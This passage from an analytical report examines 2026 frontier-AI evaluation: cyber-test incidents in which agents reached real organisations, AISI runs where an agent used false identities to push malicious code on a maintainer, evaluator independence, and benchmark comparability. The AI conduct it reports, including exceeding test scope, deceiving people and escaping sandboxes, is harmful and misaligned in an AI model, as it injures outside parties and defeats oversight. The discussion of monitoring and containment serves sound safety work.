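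The company reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. thezvi also thought biological misuse unlikely, but worried more that someone had used the access to copy the model's abilities into another model. Also in April, Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. The two accounts may describe the same event, but Anthropic had not confirmed a link.

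### Agents that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It started a review because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day.

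Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude reached the internet through an environment belonging to Irregular, a security firm that OpenAI also uses, and gained access to three organisations' systems. In four of those runs, which all affected the same organisation, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, malicious code that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

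Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were connected, so the models got out without forcing their way. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the open connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction to the same effect. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few cases.

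Either company could have caught the mistake by checking the connection before the tests, watching the logs during them or reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but it did not say in its account which company had agreed to check the network. A written list of duties like a drug sponsor's would have settled that question.

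Other developers had similar problems with the same supplier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular said that the incidents were not sandbox escapes, in which a model breaks out of an isolated computing environment, and that it had no "current open issues". According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. Meta did not confirm a press report that the model had also altered that company's internal systems.

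A shared supplier can therefore pass on an operational error to its customers as easily as a mistaken test question. It can also pass on the fix, but only if it promptly tells every customer about the first incident. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July, which is a long delay if another developer is running tests in the same kind of environment.

Nobody can calculate how often models misbehave from the figure of six runs in 141,006 without knowing how many of those runs had a live internet connection. thezvi described all 141,006 as having unintended internet access, but Anthropic had called them runs in which Claude "could have obtained" it. His broader criticism is sound, however. Anthropic argues in its risk report that its monitoring would probably reveal a badly misaligned model, yet it had failed to notice these break-ins until another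 company's accident prompted a search.

Congressman Greg Casar's office also complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached outside systems in January and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

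By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer review. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing of similar or worse severity. Irregular had built the environments for the first three incidents, and Anthropic said the same partner had built all four evaluations.

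### The UK institute's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its tests without a contractor. It deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common in such tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate comes from one difficult task with an open connection and does not apply to ordinary use.

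In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reported that AISI called this its clearest example yet of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour that no one had specifically requested and that targeted a real person. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance.

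The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They had no monitor for the evaluation itself; one might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

AISI found several causes for the agents' misbehavior. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to complete within the permitted scope. Agents also misbehaved when the prompt was correct, so the faulty prompt explains only part of the problem. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

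AISI is a government body with its own security team, and it already restricted network access in its other evaluations, so a private contractor's carelessness cannot explain this case. Its staff knew this connection was open but misjudged what the agents would do with it.

### Anthropic's requirements for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the July incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic published these practices on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and says it follows them too.

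Tests should run in a hardened sandbox that by default connects only to the model's API. The tester should keep the API keys outside the sandbox and verify the set-up before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the agreed scope.

Before starting, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. This should be done under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

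Every prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and state the limits on network use. Anthropic wants testers to write these limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet. A claim that the model has no internet access can be false, as it was in Irregular's environment, and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

During the test, an automated monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should end the test and alert a person.

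| Requirement | Irregular's environments | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, verified each time | Would have prevented all four incidents | Would have prevented the actions unless Anthropic allowed an exception |
| Test the sandbox with the model first | Would probably have revealed the open connection | Little effect, because no agent broke out |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Would have removed a likely trigger in at least two incidents | Would have helped in some runs |
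| State the limits as instructions | Might have helped | Might have helped |
| Monitor live and stop the run | Would have limited the damage | Would probably have ended the activity sooner |

Checking the connection is the most valuable of these measures for an environment that is supposed to be closed, because it is quick and does not depend on the model's judgment. Written instructions are less dependable. In the four runs that affected the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued, whereas a newer research model stopped once it had identified the target as real. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into so few cases.

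AISI's case is harder because it wanted the internet connection. A closed network is safer but less realistic, and testing a model without its usual tools may understate what an attacker could do with it. AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access and to allow only the connections a test needs. That seems better than a complete ban, provided someone also monitors the run.

The rules might not have stopped OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face, because the models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. A supervised escape attempt might have found the flaw beforehand. If it hadn't, the tester would have had to rely on live monitoring.

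The practices make the testing organisation responsible for verifying the network and watching the run, but do not require Anthropic to confirm that this was done. They also set no deadline for telling other customers or the victims about an incident. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors, and an easy first step would be a signed record of each network test.

None of these rules would have closed the gap on the human-feedback platforms, because they apply to cyber evaluations. A similar check on every route to the model could have found the problem in May 2025. Before giving contractors access, Anthropic could have sent a harmless test message that its biological classifier was set to block, then confirmed that the system stopped and recorded it.

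## How independent is an evaluator whom the developer chooses, pays or hosts?

Anthropic's rules for outside cyber testers concern the safety of the test. A tester's freedom to contradict Anthropic publicly depends on other terms, such as who pays for the work and who approves the report. Developers usually choose their own evaluators, and some also pay or host them. An evaluator can still do honest work under these arrangements, but readers need to know where the developer could have influenced the result.

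### Seven parts of independence

Independence is easier to check by looking at selection, payment and other business ties separately. A developer that selects its evaluator can pass over one known for harsh reports. If the developer also pays, the evaluator has a reason to please it. Other business between the two can matter more than the fee, because a consultancy could lose a large contract with another part of the company over a critical report.

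Limited access to a model restricts what an evaluator can find, and a developer that controls the methods also restricts which questions the evaluator can ask. The right to publish determines whether anyone outside the company learns the results. Even evaluators who charge nothing have a reason to want to be invited back, since they need the developer's permission to see the next model.

Weakness in one aspect of an evaluator's independence can undo strengths in several others. For example, an evaluator with its own funding and full freedom to publish will still miss a problem if the developer withholds the relevant records.

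Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists four conditions for evaluators. They should have expertise in testing frontier models, and they should be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. They should also have sufficient access, including to information on training and safeguards, and be free to publish without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

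What an evaluator most needs depends on the job. Buck, a LessWrong author from the nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes producing new facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing existing evidence. An evaluator who tests a model mainly needs control of the methods, while one who reviews a company's argument mainly needs to see its internal evidence.

Buck also asks whether a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. If a reviewer writes only that things look fine based on private information, readers cannot check the reasoning and have to rely entirely on the reviewer's independence. This is often the case in evaluations involving weapons, where much of the evidence is too hazardous to publish.

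A reviewer who gets too little access can give the company a low score or a best guess. A low score encourages disclosure but may be wrong. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. A best guess rewards companies for hiding bad news. Reporting the limits of the access alongside the verdict seems better than either, because readers can then take those limits into account.

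### Anthropic's three access tiers

Anthropic announced three tiers for evaluators on 15 October 2026. In the first, an evaluator carries out a narrowly defined investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, the evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third adds access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second, as CNA reported.

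Only METR's six embedded staff have reached the third tier. Anthropic's employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about a few excluded subjects. One of these is model architecture, and excluding it could matter for safety because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a public complaint from METR could embarrass it more than the removed information would have.

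SecureBio is in the first tier for its review of the weapons chapter in the August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review is finished. A reviewer whose future access and publication rights depend on the company it is judging may choose milder words, even if nobody pressures it.

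The reviewer of the weapons chapter has weaker publication rights than METR, whose published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have covered automated research and misalignment. Anthropic has reason to be more careful with biology, because a detailed finding might help an attacker. But a redaction rule limited to hazardous details would address that risk, and METR already works under such a rule.

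Faculty's terms were less settled when Anthropic chose it in September, as the two companies were still working out what Faculty's staff could see and how they would report. Anthropic is paying for the work. It also runs a joint business group with Faculty's owner, Accenture, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one evaluation contract, but if it fell out with Anthropic, it could lose the partnership as well.

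The table scores these three arrangements and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based on their public terms. "Strong" means that Anthropic has little influence over the evaluator through that part of the arrangement. For access, it means that the evaluator can see most of what it needs.

| Part | METR | SecureBio | Faculty | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Weak: Anthropic chose it | Weak: Anthropic chose it | Weak: Anthropic chose it | Partial: the government created it, but Anthropic can refuse access |
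| Payment | Strong: own funds | Unclear for this review | Weak: Anthropic pays | Strong: the government pays |
| Other business | Partial: accepts free access and tokens | Partial: helped build tests that Anthropic uses | Weak: Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic | Partial: Anthropic is helping to fund a UK biosecurity laboratory |
| Access | Strong: close to an employee's | Weak: narrow scope | Unclear | Partial: models with reduced safeguards |
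| Methods | Strong: chooses its own | Partial: own methods within a narrow scope | Unclear | Strong: builds its own tests |
| Publication | Strong: no veto, and it can dispute redactions | Weak: needs approval | Unclear | Partial: publishes reports, but depends on voluntary agreements |
| Being hired again | Partial: could lose access but not fees | Weak: promotion depends on Anthropic | Weak: could lose fees and other business | Partial: could lose access but not its budget |

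Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the importance of each part depends on the job. Faculty could be a good choice for finding faults that Anthropic wants to repair, since both sides gain from an honest private report. It is a poorer choice for reassuring the public that a risk is low. Of the four, AISI has the funding that least threatens its independence, but a government that wants investment from AI companies has its own interests.

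None of the four scores well on selection. Even METR, with the strongest terms, is there because Anthropic invited it.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters, in a report that The Indian Express carried, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later.

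The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable. According to its *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. But an employee who watched every interview would discourage colleagues from speaking freely.

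The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model is commercially sensitive, but it also helps an evaluator judge how far the model's abilities might have advanced. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they give a developer a lot of control over what the evaluator publishes if the developer also decides what counts as confidential.

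Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, while it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. SecureBio does not fit this distinction well, because it still needs approval even though it had helped build tests for Anthropic and had reviewed one risk report. Anthropic may regard SecureBio as new to this kind of review, but it has not said when it stops treating an evaluator as new.

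OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also published seven principles for outside assessors in September, which include giving the developer time to fix problems before findings are published. Any delay needs a deadline. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that the company's reasoning is poor.

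Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to fail this condition. METR, which receives free tokens, probably meets it, although a nonprofit that needed millions of dollars' worth of tokens would meet it less clearly.

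A developer can influence an evaluator's report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was planned for two days at OpenAI but took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

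The researchers stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they had noted. The same statement appears at the top of beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). To their credit, the researchers also admitted they worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this worry had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. Their admission is direct evidence that the wish to be invited back can affect a report even when no fee is involved.

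Similar pressures affected METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers several companies. METR avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the project silently and that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR stood by its conclusions but called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

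### OpenAI's dismissals and its embedded assessors

Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers say OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

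OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had discussed in their public letter. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* also reports OpenAI's statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors at the time.

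In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account of the firings is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation.

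The dismissals matter for evaluators whichever account is right, because employees often know which test failed or which result a report left out, and they will be less willing to mention it if they think they could be fired for it. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the employee and the company's secrets. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff.

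Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end its relationship with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR now has embedded work at two rival developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures, cool-off periods, disputes and publication.

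ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Checks whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes what it finds |
| METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
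| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests |

None of these projects reviews biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. For those risks, OpenAI still depends on its own staff and on shorter outside engagements, such as SecureBio's six weekdays with GPT-5.5.

Critics argue that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for embedded work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State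 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but agreed that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. The restriction on conversations seems the most serious weakness, because an evaluator can ask for a document only if it knows the document exists, and employees are the most likely to mention one.

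### What outside review has achieved

METR produced the clearest result so far in May, when it found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

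METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it also had evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. METR assessed the conclusion separately from the argument for it, which told readers more than a pass or fail would have, because a company that reaches the right conclusion through poor reasoning may get the next one wrong.

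According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could do this partly because it had private evidence from an earlier review. That evidence included five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before the company responded. Other evaluators could easily copy this practice.

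The case does not show what would happen if an evaluator rejected a company's conclusion as well as its argument, particularly just before a release. METR's later reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, cover the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research.

Outsiders have also found faults in working systems. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from Redwood, had also found new vulnerabilities. A company can accept findings like these more easily than criticism of its reasoning, because its engineers can reproduce and fix the flaws.

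SecureBio's pilot review brought outside biologists into the assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological chapter, though nobody outside the company had to approve the chapter. The review set a precedent, but a reviewer with only the February chapter would have had little chance of finding the gap in Anthropic's biological filters on its human-feedback platforms, and an embedded biologist who could trace every route to the model would have had a better chance.

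### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether changing auditors' incentives makes their reports more truthful. They ran the study in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the state regulator.

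The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- a separate team repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

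Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, such as soot, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a reading was within the limit.

The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest people.

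The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment could not show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller effect.

AI evaluation has parts of this system. METR and AISI do not depend on developers' fees, and several organisations sometimes test the same model, as AISI and Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra. But no outside body assigns evaluators to developers, at random or otherwise, and nobody routinely repeats a random sample of an evaluator's tests. There is also no central fund that pays for all assessments. The closest thing is the Frontier Model Forum's research money, which comes from the developers.

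Repeat checks would be the easiest part to adopt for automated tests. Suppose a second team reruns a random 20% of an evaluator's tests and always recognises a false result. An evaluator who falsified five results would have a 67% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8^5), and one who falsified ten would have an 89% chance. Developers would need to keep the tested version of the model and let the second team use it with the same settings.

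The comparison with Gujarat is weaker for expert judgment. A second team can check a soot reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two virologists may honestly disagree about how much a model would help someone make a weapon. A second opinion would still show how much experts disagree. Random assignment is also difficult if only a few people have the right expertise or security clearance. A neutral body could instead approve a small panel for each field and choose evaluators from it, which would at least stop developers from picking the most sympathetic member.

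### What the rules require

The strongest commitment to use outside evaluators is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

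Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test these models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer still selects the evaluator, so the code does not remove the incentive that produced false reports in Gujarat.

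American state law has so far done more to encourage disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. Another California bill, AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from 2027 and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A public register of complaints could help developers choose careful evaluators and help the public notice poor choices.

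Evaluators have also written voluntary standards. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED advises evaluators to disclose as much as possible by default, including enough for others to judge the limits of a test. Evaluators can follow such advice only if their contracts allow it. NDTV reported that METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its embedded work at Anthropic.

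The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the one-page text does not say how companies should carry it out. OpenAI cites the accord when explaining its embedded assessments, and Anthropic mentions it when announcing METR's access. A company could also claim to meet the measure by paying a firm of its own choice for a report that the firm is not allowed to publish.

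## How can assessments stay comparable from one model to the next?

An independent evaluator's results can mislead readers about progress even when reported honestly, because much besides the model changes between assessments. Developers recruit different experts, revise questions, find better ways to prompt the model and sometimes change the threshold. Most of these changes improve the latest assessment, but they make it harder to tell whether a new model scored higher because it is more dangerous or because the assessment changed.

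### What changed during 2026

Anthropic ran its crop-disease exercise with Claude Mythos 5 and again with Mythos 5.1, using the same imaginary disease. In June it reported that two of the three generalist teams using Mythos 5 had beaten all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. In September the specialists using Mythos 5.1 came out slightly ahead. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so one unusually strong or weak biologist could explain the reversal. The results therefore don't establish that the newer model does less to make up for missing expertise, and Anthropic considers that model modestly more capable.

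The tests used also change from one model to the next. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic dropped a SecureBio test of "creative biology" because expert red teaming had superseded it. Experts can probably judge originality better than an automated test can, but Anthropic lost a score it could have compared with those of earlier models. In May it assessed Claude Opus 4.8 without any human panels because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos Preview. The weapons assessment of Opus 4.8 therefore included neither the old creativity test nor its replacement. Anthropic had given the creativity test little weight in earlier decisions, so losing it probably made little practical difference.

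Changes in elicitation are harder to spot. In April ten biologists, each working with Mythos Preview, tried to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic repeated the trial with Mythos 5 but used five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced language model user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, though every plan still had critical gaps. Some of that uplift may have come from the experienced users' skill at prompting.

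When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, its biologists wanted to compare the model with the earlier GPT-5.4, but SecureBio found direct comparison "difficult due to differing guardrails". Its automated refusal test had a similar problem because GPT-5.4's results included refusals by OpenAI's safety classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the GPT-5.5 assessment. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests, but SecureBio could not conclude from this that the released product would be less safe.

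Computing budgets can change by accident. While testing Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research, Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), although they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and updated its scores, but the new scores did not change any earlier decision.

Participants' time limits also vary. In Anthropic's trials on writing a virology protocol, participants using Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 critical errors, and those using the newer Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Everyone had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three. Anthropic warned that the different conditions might explain some of the differences. Each group had ten people, so chance might explain the rest.

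### A new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic sets its capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026.

Under Anthropic's April definition, a model reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it could "significantly help" threat actors make chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help because they made people more productive in general. It had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording.

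The revision took effect on 26 May. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to complete the whole process, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The new definition covers a wider range of damage, since it drops the comparison with COVID-19 and refers only to catastrophic harm, but it counts fewer kinds of help from a model.

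The new wording made a difference within weeks. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but thought it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems to be significant help. thezvi objected that the new definition covers only substituting for scarce experts and excludes other ways a model might contribute.

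In Anthropic's defence, it had explained its interpretation publicly before it released Mythos 5, and the new wording better describes what its expert panels had been measuring. But "below CB-2" meant something different in June than in April. Anthropic could have made the two findings comparable by judging the next one or two models under both definitions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer grades, are much easier to keep constant. Ho and Berg considered them the only biological tests with results that are easy to compare over time and between companies. Of the three most common benchmarks in 2025, they thought SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was the most informative about the risk of biological weapons.

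The VCT has 322 questions on practical virology, mostly about troubleshooting experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. SecureBio recommends a format in which a model has to identify all the correct answers to a question, which is much harder than picking one.

The choice of format can hide progress. In its report on o3, OpenAI used the easier version, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of that report alone could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*).

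These are the published scores in the harder format, roughly in order of release:

| Model | VCT score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 35% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 44% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56%; 59% on the updated test | Anthropic |
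| Claude Opus 5 | 59%; 55% on the updated test | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% on the updated test | Anthropic |

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude had gone from below the experts' average to well above it within a year. The best scores have changed little since Mythos Preview, and small differences between recent models mean less than the decimal places suggest. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of 0.3 points, which is too small to include the luck of which questions are in the test. If the 322 questions are a random sample of everything a virologist might ask, the 95% margin is about 5.5 points either way. Comparisons between two models on the same questions are more precise, but only if the set-up stays the same.

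Anthropic's 2026 update of the test lowered Opus 5's score by four points and raised Mythos 5's by three. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, no fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones.

### How to count refusals

GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT's questions, perhaps because SecureBio had left overtly hazardous material out of the test. Refusals are a bigger problem on a related test about especially dangerous human pathogens, where Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

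SecureBio handles refusals with a refusal-corrected score, which leaves out the questions a model refused. If the model refuses mostly the harder questions, this score overstates its ability. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates its ability if it could have answered some of them. Suppose a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 65% of the remaining questions right. It has correctly answered 42% of the whole test, but could have reached 77% if it knew the answer to every question it refused. A developer could publish both figures to show readers how uncertain the result is.

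It can also be unclear whether a model has refused. In one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still earned points, because it often suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A refusal-corrected score leaves out such runs, even though the user got useful help. The best solution is to test a version trained not to refuse, as SecureBio later did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

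### After models pass every expert

GPT-5.5 was the second model SecureBio had tested, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the VCT. Before models reached that level, SecureBio could report what share of experts a model had outscored, but any better model will now also be in the 100th percentile. A rise from 52% to 60% would still mean more correct answers, but no human result shows what a score of 60% means or whether the extra knowledge would help an attacker.

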